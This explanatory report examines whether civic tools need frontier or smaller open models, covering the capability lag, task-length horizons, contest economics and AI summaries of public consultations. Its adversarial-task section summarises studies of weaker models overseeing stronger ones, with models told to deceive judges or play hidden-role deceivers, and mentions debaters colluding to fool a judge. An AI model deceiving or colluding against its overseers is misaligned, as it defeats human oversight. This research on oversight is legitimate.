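# How much model capability tools for citizens and overseers actually need

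## What counts as a small, open or frontier model, and how large is the gap?

A civic tool is an AI tool that serves citizens, their advocates or the people who oversee institutions. Such tools summarise comments from thousands of residents to a planning authority, help a claimant find the right benefit, draft an appeal against an insurer's refusal, bargain on a tenant's behalf or search an agency's records for errors. Most of them rely on a large language model, a program that learned from a very large body of examples to produce text, and the tool's builder has to choose which model to use. A charity or local newspaper will often use one that is smaller, cheaper or some months older than the model used by the firm or agency on the other side, and people disagree about how much that matters.

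According to the sufficiency view, a modest model is good enough for most civic work. A benefits letter has to name the right form, deadline and grounds, and once a model does this reliably, a more capable one adds little. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes large savings once a freely licensed model can do a given task. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that such models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, and a good deal of casework is repetitive. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026) covers a blogger who found that a model on a home graphics card could handle nearly every task in his own work, and who cut back his paid subscriptions.

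People who hold the parity view think citizens and overseers need a model about as capable as their opponent's. They argue that if an insurer uses AI to write and defend its refusals, the result of an appeal depends on which side argues better, so a tool that improved over the past year is no help if the insurer's improved more. They therefore regard any delay in getting a comparable model as a lasting disadvantage. They can also quote Interconnects, which describes the best closed models as continually opening up more valuable tasks while open ones remain in "perpetual catch-up".

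### Three kinds of model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output), anyone can download and run. Users of a closed model send their questions to the maker's servers and never hold a copy of the model. A small model can run on one ordinary computer or a single server card, which currently means it has up to roughly 30 billion parameters. Others use different limits. In *Qwen3.8 27B*, a score sheet from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, small models have 4 to 40 billion parameters and large ones have more than 150 billion.

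Open-weight models can be very large. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as Qwen 3.8 27B, the small model that Alibaba released that August. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes running the Alibaba model on a laptop from a compressed file of 17 gigabytes. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but at the same rate of compression it would take up nearly 1,800 gigabytes, the memory of more than seventy 24-gigabyte graphics cards, so running it takes a data centre.

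Product names are no guide to size either. The American company Thinking Machines sells a model called Inkling 2 Small that has 594 billion parameters and, according to *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026), needs data-centre hardware. Its Inkling 2 Mini has 26 billion parameters and fits on a 32-gigabyte Mac. So a civic group that reports using "an open model" may be running one on an office laptop or renting a service hosted elsewhere, and the two differ a great deal in ability.

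### How far open-weight models trail

Lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a given class of models reaching it. Researchers usually measure it by taking an open model's score, finding the first closed model that scored as high, and counting the days between them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was slightly lower, at three months and 7 points.

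An average of this kind is a poor guide to any one model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). But the uncertainty interval around that score runs from 148 to 159, and the one around GPT-5.5 from 155 to 166, so a lag in months between any two models is a rough figure. Closed models are also not always strong. GPT-5.4 nano, a cut-down closed model that a low-budget tool might well use, scored ten points below the full GPT-5.4 from the same month.

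The most recent comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led the closed models with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open ones with 337, a level that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A public body that relies on open models but can't use Chinese ones is therefore about six months behind the closed models, rather than three.

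Raschka's figures also show that a model's lag grows after release, which averages hide. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, simply because 29 days had passed. A charity that installs a model and leaves it alone for a year therefore has the lag at release plus the year. A model's scores can also fall behind quickly when competitors release new models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that in October the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' other scale, the Intelligence Index, ahead of three closed flagship models and 3 points behind the leader. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points, although some of the change may come from Artificial Analysis' periodic revisions to the index's tests.

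The gap has not shrunk steadily. The research firm SemiAnalysis averages results from four tests, setting the best result of each period at 100. Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o at 95.5. Extrapolating from such progress is risky. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin named 3 December 2026 as the day a frontier-level open model would come out. Raschka counted 93 days on that same date.

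The measured lag also depends on the tests. One 2026 analysis used 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with questions the testers keep private. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and the open DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. Based on about 110 crossings, the analysis estimated a current lag of four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

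The most likely reason the gap doubles on private benchmarks is that public questions end up in training. Developers gather text from the web, including the questions and often the answers, and do not filter all of it out. They may also adjust a model until its score on a well-known test goes up. Both practices raise the score more than they improve the model's ability. The authors suspect that developers of open models do more of this, while the large closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. If that is right, the gap on private benchmarks is the better guide for a civic tool, since no claimant's file was ever on a public benchmark, though even that figure may be too low.

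The estimate may also be too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and faults in those companies' set-ups can lower the scores. Closed laboratories also had some exposure to two of the "private" benchmarks, which would have helped their models cross thresholds early. Epoch AI's measurements of particular skills fall in between. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026). For work unlike any popular benchmark, a lag of six to nine months seems a safer assumption than three or four.

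### Models that run on one machine

All of these figures concern the strongest open models, which few civic groups could run for themselves. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a single top-end gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model by the Korean company LG scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

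A newer, second-hand figure is consistent with this. Local Model Watch reproduces a forum user's comparison of ECI scores, in which Qwen 3.8 27B (released 14 August 2026) has 153 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (released 24 November 2025) has 152. The lag was therefore nearly nine months when Qwen was released. By December 2026 that level of ability was a year old, but newer small models had come out, including Inkling 2 Mini, which its maker reports is better at coding.

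Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen 3.8 27B first among 135 open models of its size class, with 52 points on the Intelligence Index against a median of 9. This score is not directly comparable with the 55 in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, because the two come from different versions of the index and the firm replaced several of the tests between them. The scores therefore do not show that a model that runs on a laptop comes within three points of the largest open models.

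People who use small models for paid work tend to find them useful but in need of supervision. Ellis (2026), who owns a small software business, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that the graphics card he bought for earlier Qwen models paid for itself within two or three months. He still does not trust the models unsupervised, because they fall into endless loops and make things up, especially when he compresses them to fit a consumer card. On Willison's laptop, the newer model at its default setting took 21 minutes to produce a single drawing, and most of that time went on reasoning. Commenters cited by Local Model Watch had the same trouble with loops and compared the model to Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line, rather than to Opus. These are anecdotes, nearly all from programmers, but they fit Epoch AI's warning and suggest that the gap is somewhat longer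 than nine months.

### From months to length of task

A legal-aid office cannot work out from a lag in months what its tool will fail to do. One way to translate the lag into tasks is to use the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

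*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, a model that is *L* months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lag shortens the horizon by a factor of about 2.2 (2^(4/3.6)).

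| Lag | Doublings missed | Tasks shorter by a factor of | Horizon if the frontier is at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.83 | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 1.11 | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 9 months | 2.50 | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |
| 12 months | 3.33 | 10.1 | 2.7 hours |

A nine-month lag therefore reduces more than three working days to a little over half a working day. This illustration is for software tasks and should not be applied to casework without adjustment.

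The factors are more reliable than the hours. In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A change of up to 10% in the doubling time would put the factor for a nine-month lag between 4.8 and 6.9.

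Other kinds of work may follow a different curve. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons of this sort, at 80% success, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than what the two companies observed, and OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. Epoch AI likewise found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way. A lag of a given length leaves a smaller gap when growth is slower. If the horizon for some kind of office work doubled every seven months, a nine-month lag would shorten it by a factor of 2.4 instead of 5.7.

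The conversion also assumes that a model four months behind on a general index is four months behind in the length of task it can complete, but it may be further behind. METR measured a horizon of 58 minutes for Moonshot's open Kimi K2 of November 2025, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released almost nine months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap at the time was three months.

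Finally, every lag given here is measured from the day a closed model became public, but laboratories hold stronger models than they release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier, in private. According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Some institutions have privileged access to unreleased models, and they gain that head start on top of the published lag. A four-month lag then becomes eight months, and the factor in the software example rises from 2.2 to 4.7.

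## When does a gap in capability change the outcome?

A model limited to tasks a fifth as long as those the best models can handle may still fill in a housing-benefit form without a mistake. The same model may do badly in a negotiation with a landlord's agent, where the main difference is that somebody is working against it.

In a cooperative task, such as translating a school's letter for a parent, the result depends on how well someone does the work, and nobody works against them. Once the parent understands the letter, a better translator adds nothing. In an adversarial task, such as haggling over a used car, the result depends on doing better than an opponent who responds.

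*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) draws much the same distinction in economics, between ordinary production, in which people combine their inputs cooperatively, and litigation, lobbying and advertising, in which the inputs come from parties who want opposite results. Many civic jobs involve both kinds of work. Finding the right form and deadline for an insurance appeal is cooperative, while answering the insurer's reply is adversarial, so a tool can be adequate for the first task but outmatched in the second.

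### Minimum ability and saturation

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They treat supervision as a game between players of unequal ability, and assume that skill at any game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a player is hopeless and slightly more ability doesn't help (the average toddler never wins at chess). Above the minimum, skill rises in a straight line. Beyond a certain point, called saturation, more ability adds nothing, which is why two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. If *g* is general ability and *E* is skill at the task:

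- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ when *g* ≤ *g*₁
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₂ when *g* ≥ *g*₂

Here *g*₁ is the minimum ability, *g*₂ is the saturation point, and *α* is the number of points of task skill a player gains from each extra point of general ability.

Both kinds of ability are Elo ratings, a scale from chess in which the difference between two players gives the chance that each wins. A player whose task rating is *d* points lower than the opponent's wins with probability

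*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

The weaker side's chance is therefore about 36% at a gap of 100 points, 24% at 200 and 9% at 400.

The *d* in this formula is the gap in skill at the task, which can be much smaller or larger than the gap in general ability. Suppose a task has a minimum of 1000 and saturates at 1300, *α* is 1, and both sides have the same curve. The table shows the effect of a 200-point gap in general ability at different levels.

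| Weaker side's general rating | Stronger side's general rating | Gap in task skill | Weaker side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 900 | 0 | 50% |
| 1050 | 1250 | 200 | 24% |
| 1200 | 1400 | 100 | 36% |
| 1350 | 1550 | 0 | 50% |

The gap doesn't disadvantage the weaker side when both sides are past saturation or when neither can do the task at all, though the second case doesn't help a claimant. If *α* were 2, the gap in the second row would double to 400 points and the weaker side's chance of winning would fall to 9%. In many disputes the two sides have different jobs and so different curves. The chance past saturation may then be well above or below 50%, but it no longer depends on who has the better model.

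Engels and colleagues checked the three stages with a counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then answering each of the opponent's moves with the number that makes the two moves add up to five. Once a model has found this strategy, no opponent can beat it when it starts, however capable. The researchers had various models write programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the predicted pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models. They measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. This measure is imperfect because people may also vote for a pleasant style.

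### Whether weaker models catch up

Saturation is also a reason to expect cheap models to become good enough for many cooperative tasks. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose spending on computation grows about 3.6-fold a year with one whose budget never grows. Better chips and algorithms multiply both developers' effective computation by about 3.9 a year, so the richer developer's grows about 14-fold in total. But each further multiplication reduces a model's prediction errors by less, so the difference between the two developers' models eventually shrinks towards zero.

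The difference grows before it shrinks. With the paper's main estimate of the returns to computation, it peaks a little over three years after the fixed budget was enough for a leading model. With an older estimate, it peaks after about ten years. So the widening gap between open and closed models since January 2025 neither contradicts nor supports the theory. Gundlach and colleagues also name adversarial settings as a possible exception.

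*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the gap between a stronger and a weaker model closes depends on how capability is measured. If the measure has a ceiling, such as the percentage of forms a model fills in correctly, both models end up close to it. If the measure has no ceiling, the gap closes only when the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. The length of task a model can complete has no obvious ceiling, and so far it has grown much faster than that.

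A more capable model can therefore make a noticeable difference to one user and almost none to another doing the same work. A charity that sends a hundred letters a year will hardly notice whether a model gets 99% or 99.5% of them right. For a national service that sends a million, the better model reduces the number of faulty letters from 10,000 to 5,000. According to Fogelson and colleagues, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation, so the most expensive models still have an advantage on this measure.

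In chess, how much a better engine helps depends on the opponent. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can already beat a world champion, so a better engine gives no further advantage against a human, though it may still decide a game against another engine. Similarly, a tool good enough to contest a clerk's decisions may stop being good enough when the agency replaces the clerk with a model it upgrades every few months.

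### Results from debate and Mafia

After the counting game, Engels and colleagues turned to games that resemble supervision more closely. In debate, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source text decides who is right. On the TruthfulQA question set, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Results were similar on two other question sets, and on a fourth, capability made little difference in either role. This is mildly good news for anyone whose case goes before a competent judge. But in each test the same model played both debaters, so the tests didn't measure how a weak advocate would fare against a strong one.

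In the game Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent who removes one of them each night. Each day, the players discuss their suspicions and vote somebody out. General ability helped in both roles, but it helped the villagers more. If all models improved at the same rate, detection would improve relative to deception, at least with five detectors and one deceiver, the only arrangement the researchers tried.

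The paper's best-known figures are success rates for the overseer of 51.7% in debate and 13.5% in Mafia, at a general capability gap of 400 points. The rates in its other games were about 10%. These figures are calculated for oversight in stages, not measured in matches between a weak model and a much stronger one. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next, until the chain reaches the strongest model. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For example, three stages with an 80% chance each would all succeed 51% of the time. The researchers chose the number of stages that gave the best result for each game.

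A judge who guesses in a debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than tossing a coin. The figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 300 points apart, and the calculation assumes that skill keeps rising in a straight line. For civic tools, the rates are probably too high, if anything. A tenants' association has only one stage, because it can't turn its landlord's model into a trusted assistant for checking a stronger one, and on the same curves a single stage can't do better than the best number of stages.

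Engels and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to. The models played only single stages, and success in one stage may be correlated with success in the next. More advanced debaters might also cooperate to fool the judge. The experiments date from early 2025, so even their strongest models are far behind today's. Later work such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about weak judges.

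More recent games suggest that the Mafia result depends on the rules. *SocialGym* (2026) rated models separately for deceiving and for playing for the honest majority in several hidden-role games. In Undercover, the majority's advantage grew with the model's strength, from less than 70 points for the four smallest models to 568 for GPT-5-mini. In Chameleon, every model was better at the deceiver's role. Random play already gives the deceiver 200 points in that game, but the models added 138 more on average. Giving everybody a better model therefore helps honest players in some games and deceivers in others.

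The rules of a contest can also make a gap in capability matter less. *RuleSmith* (2026) adjusted a strategy game until two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model were evenly matched. The small model then won 41% to 55% of its games against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger Google models. The figures each come from a single evaluation, so they only illustrate that a contest between very unequal players can still be close.

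### When the opponent spends a hundred times more

Elo ratings compare players by skill, but a claimant often worries more about the other side's resources. An insurer can pay for more lawyers, more expert reports and more computation. Economists describe such situations with a contest function, which turns each side's effort into a chance of winning. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 essay *Efficient Rent-Seeking*. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, describe its original setting, in which two players bid for a political favour and the higher bidder is likely to get it but not certain to. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' efforts, the side that spends *x* wins with probability

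*p* = *x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*).

The exponent *r* determines how strongly effort affects the result. At *r* = 0 effort makes no difference and each side wins half the time, and if *r* is infinite the side that makes more effort always wins. Against an opponent who makes 100 times the effort, the weaker side's chance of winning is about 1% at *r* = 1, 9% at *r* = 0.5 and 39% at *r* = 0.1. A hundredfold disadvantage can therefore be overwhelming or fairly minor, depending on the kind of contest.

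The exponent *r* also affects how much each side spends. Baye and colleagues show that when *r* is at most 2 and the sides are equal, each side's best strategy is to spend *r*/4 of the prize's value. They also report an experiment by Millner and Pratt in which the two players together spent 56% of the prize's value at *r* = 1 and 84% at *r* = 3. When effort is more decisive, both sides have to spend more, and the poorer side runs out of money sooner.

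Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, show that the Elo formula for the chance of winning has exactly Tullock's form if a player's strength is some resource raised to the power *r*. An opponent with 100 times the resource then leads by 800*r* Elo points, which is 400 points at *r* = 0.5 and 80 at *r* = 0.1.

Neumann and Gros also measured the exponent by training about two thousand copies of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, on Connect Four and Pentago. The exponent was about 0.88 for network size and 0.55 for training computation. A player with a hundredth of its opponent's training computation should therefore score about 7%. The relationship stopped holding only near perfect play, where extra size and computation no longer helped, as expected under saturation. These exponents are probably too high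 for most civic disputes, because a board game has no judge and neither player starts with the facts on its side.

Under Tullock's formula, a side that spends nothing always loses to a side that spends anything, which is implausible. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which each side's chance of winning depends on the difference between what the two sides spend instead of the ratio. It has the same mathematical shape as the Elo formula. In one of his examples, a side that spends nothing still gets 6.7% of the prize. Hirshleifer considers this version more suitable when information is imperfect and the stronger side gets tired or distracted. That seems to describe many large bureaucracies, where a one-line appeal sometimes succeeds because a reviewer happens to notice the mistake.

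### Five questions to ask of any task

Few people will know *α* or *r* for a benefits tribunal, but answering five questions gives a rough idea of how much a capability gap will matter.

1. Does an opponent adapt? The eligibility rules for a benefit don't change in response to a well-written claim, so a tool that handles them today will handle them until the legislature or the agency changes them. A firm that studies successful complaints and rewrites its refusals can make the same tool useless within months. Fogelson and colleagues list the ability to adapt to active defenders among the skills for which a lead may last.

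2. Is the result relative? If everybody who meets a standard gets a permit, an applicant needs only a model that is good enough to meet it. If a city has one grant to give and a hundred applicants, being good enough may not help, even if the applicants never see each other's work. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, a winner-takes-all reward can always go to the strongest model, however small its lead becomes. Luck softens this, because a tiny lead then gives only a slightly better chance.

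3. Does a neutral party decide? In a negotiation nobody does, and the stronger side keeps whatever it can get. A court also looks at the merits. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, model a lawsuit whose result depends both on who was really at fault and on how hard each side fights, and find that justice depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. Suppose that the facts multiply the weight of a claimant's case by ten. Against an opponent who spends 100 times more, the claimant's chance rises from 9% to 50% at *r* = 0.5, and from 39% to 86% at *r* = 0.1. A neutral party can also have biases. In the model by Skaperdas and Vaidya, if both sides know exactly which way the audience leans, the side that puts in more resources is certain to win.

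4. Can somebody check the claims cheaply? An earlier draft of *Persuasion as a Contest* by Skaperdas and Vaidya (2005) summarises a result that Milgrom and Roberts published in 1986. If both parties can get conclusive evidence for free and can't make false claims, competition between them can fully inform even an unsophisticated judge. Real disputes rarely meet these conditions, but some come much closer than others. Anyone can look up whether a policy covers physiotherapy, and a small model that quotes the right clause has done all that a frontier model could. Whether a particular patient needs twenty sessions or ten is much harder to check, and there the quality of the argument counts for more.

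5. Is time short? A small model that takes twenty minutes over one answer on a laptop is no use in a live hearing, but it may be fine for an appeal due in a month, when a volunteer also has time to correct its mistakes. More time can even make up for the lag. An agency's decision stays the same after publication, so a watchdog whose models are nine months behind can go through it nine months later with a model as good as the best one available when the agency wrote it. This works for an audit of past decisions, but not for an objection that the watchdog has to file within two weeks.

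## Can small models summarise and group public opinion?

When a city asks residents whether to close its high street to cars, it may get several thousand replies that somebody has to summarise and group. Nearly everybody involved wants an accurate account, so the task is mostly cooperative, and a small model ought to do it well.

Public bodies already use AI for this work. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that US federal agencies are deploying language models to categorise public comments on proposed rules. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a similar system for the 4,325 responses the European Commission received in 2025 about its planned Digital Fairness Act. Cost is part of the attraction. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that models can replace the trained staff who read, sort and condense thousands of contributions,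 and notes that the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

### Grouping people by their votes

Polis, an open-source platform that became known through its use in Taiwan in 2014 and 2015, groups people without a language model. The organiser writes a few short statements, such as "Shops would lose customers without parking". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) collected data from 271 Polis conversations, with more than 8.6 million votes in total. Recent users of Polis or closely related platforms include the UK's Department for Education, the Dutch province of South Holland and a national service in Finland.

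The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Many cells are empty because most people leave before voting on every statement. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes the three steps that follow. The software first fills the empty cells with estimates. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that replaces the many columns with a few new ones while preserving as much of the difference between people as possible. If residents who want to keep the parking spaces usually also oppose a cycle lane, one new column can represent both opinions.

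In the last step, the software groups people who are close together on the map. It places a few centre points, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly (*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, 2025). In December 2024, the Taiwanese consultation project vTaiwan used the method on the votes of 104 people about AI regulation. The report identified five groups, and the organisers used the results to guide a workshop in Taipei.

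An ordinary laptop can do all of this, so it makes no difference who has the better language model. The weaknesses are in the method. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* objects that filling in missing votes attributes views to people who never expressed them, and that some people end up in a group whose centre is far from their own opinions. Gelauff points out that the developers chose the limit of five groups, so a Polis report can't show a sixth however divided the public is. Polis also builds each new grouping on the previous one, so outsiders can't reproduce the published groups from the exported votes.

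Software can cluster free-text comments in the same way as votes once an embedding model has turned each comment into a list of numbers, with similar lists for comments with similar meanings. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used an embedding model that produces 384 numbers per comment to form eight topic groups from 1,000 Americans' answers about how AI had changed their lives. Embedding models like this one are far smaller than the language models that write summaries, so a charity could easily group comments by topic too.

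### How 18 models summarised 3,000 opinions

Somebody still has to write up what the groups think, and the choice of language model could matter for that task. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested this with a data set called DeliberationBank. The researchers put each of ten questions to 300 people in the United States, which gave them 3,000 opinions. Five questions had two opposing answers, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping.

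Five models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions, and the researchers recruited six new people to judge each summary, 4,500 people in all. Each judge wrote their own opinion on the question and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

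The researchers trained a small model on these judgements so that they could rank 18 models without recruiting thousands more people. The small model uses a person's opinion to predict how that person would rate a summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores of ten of the 18 models.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | not published | 0.622 |
| GPT-5 | not published | 0.617 |
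| Claude Opus 4 | not published | 0.614 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.609 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 0.593 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.550 |

When the scores are converted back to the judges' five-point scale, the best model gets about 4.0 and the worst about 3.4. Qwen3-32B, which fits on a single graphics card, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because its summaries were more neutral. Larger Qwen models tended to do better than smaller ones, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the 30-billion-parameter one. On these figures, a charity that replaced a good small model with the best one available would gain very little.

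The models are also old now, and the small Qwen 3.8 27B scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. If general ability carries over to summarising, today's small models should write summaries about as good as the best in this test.

Scores rose as the number of opinions given to the models increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. This looks like saturation, although it may also mean that the models made poor use of the additional opinions.

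### The views that summaries leave out

All 18 models were worse at representing minority views. The researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. On US tariff policy, the summaries scored up to 0.08 lower at representing people who said yes than at representing the others, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. This gap is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst models. On the question about how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was only about 0.02.

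The researchers also used embeddings to find opinions that were unlike the others. Across all ten questions, these unusual opinions scored between 0.031 and 0.040 lower than the rest, depending on the model. That range is narrow, which suggests that a better model would hardly help. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was about 0.001.

Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a short summary can't give every view the same space. One of the unusual opinions came from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha, which a policymaker doesn't need to know. A wheelchair user's objection to a high street plan might be just as rare and much more important, but both omissions count the same in the score. A civic group could use the same embedding method to find the most unusual tenth of the comments, or 400 out of 4,000, and have a volunteer read them.

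### How far to trust the scores

The small judging model is evidence for the sufficiency view. It is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that reads text but doesn't write it. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's actual judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The best large general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only about 0.20, or 0.27 after the researchers showed it five worked examples. DeBERTa also took 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the large models took more than eight seconds.

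But a correlation of 0.48 is only moderate, and all the scores in the table depend on it. When the researchers tried the judge on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. Fine-tuning a much larger model, GPT-4.1, on the same judgements didn't solve the problem. A council with a new question therefore can't rely on this judge to predict which summary residents would prefer.

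The smallest models' scores are the least trustworthy. People rated summaries from only five models, the smallest of which was Qwen3-32B, so nobody checked whether readers would find a summary by Qwen3-1.7B nearly as good as one by GPT-5. Even among the five, the judge's ranking for how well summaries reflected people's views had a rank correlation of just 0.60 with the human ranking, which a random ordering would match or exceed about one time in six. DeliberationBank is decent evidence that a 32-billion-parameter model could keep up with the large models of 2025, but it provides little evidence about models that run on a phone.

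The test also can't detect opinions the model has made up, because the judge compares the summary with only one opinion at a time. Other tests look for this kind of error. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how the company Vectara has tracked since 2023 how often models given a source text contradict it or add information to it. A consultation needs both checks, since a summary can be accurate about every comment it mentions and still leave out the views of many residents.

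### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Some tools go beyond summarising and propose a position that participants might share. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested in a series of studies with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Participants in groups of about five each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted group statements, the participants ranked them and criticised the winner, and the system then wrote revised versions for them to rank again.

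The system uses two models. One writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32. The other predicts how each participant would rank them, based on what that person wrote. Ordinary software then counts the predicted rankings as ballots in a ranked-choice election, and the participants see the winning statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, explains this process in more detail.

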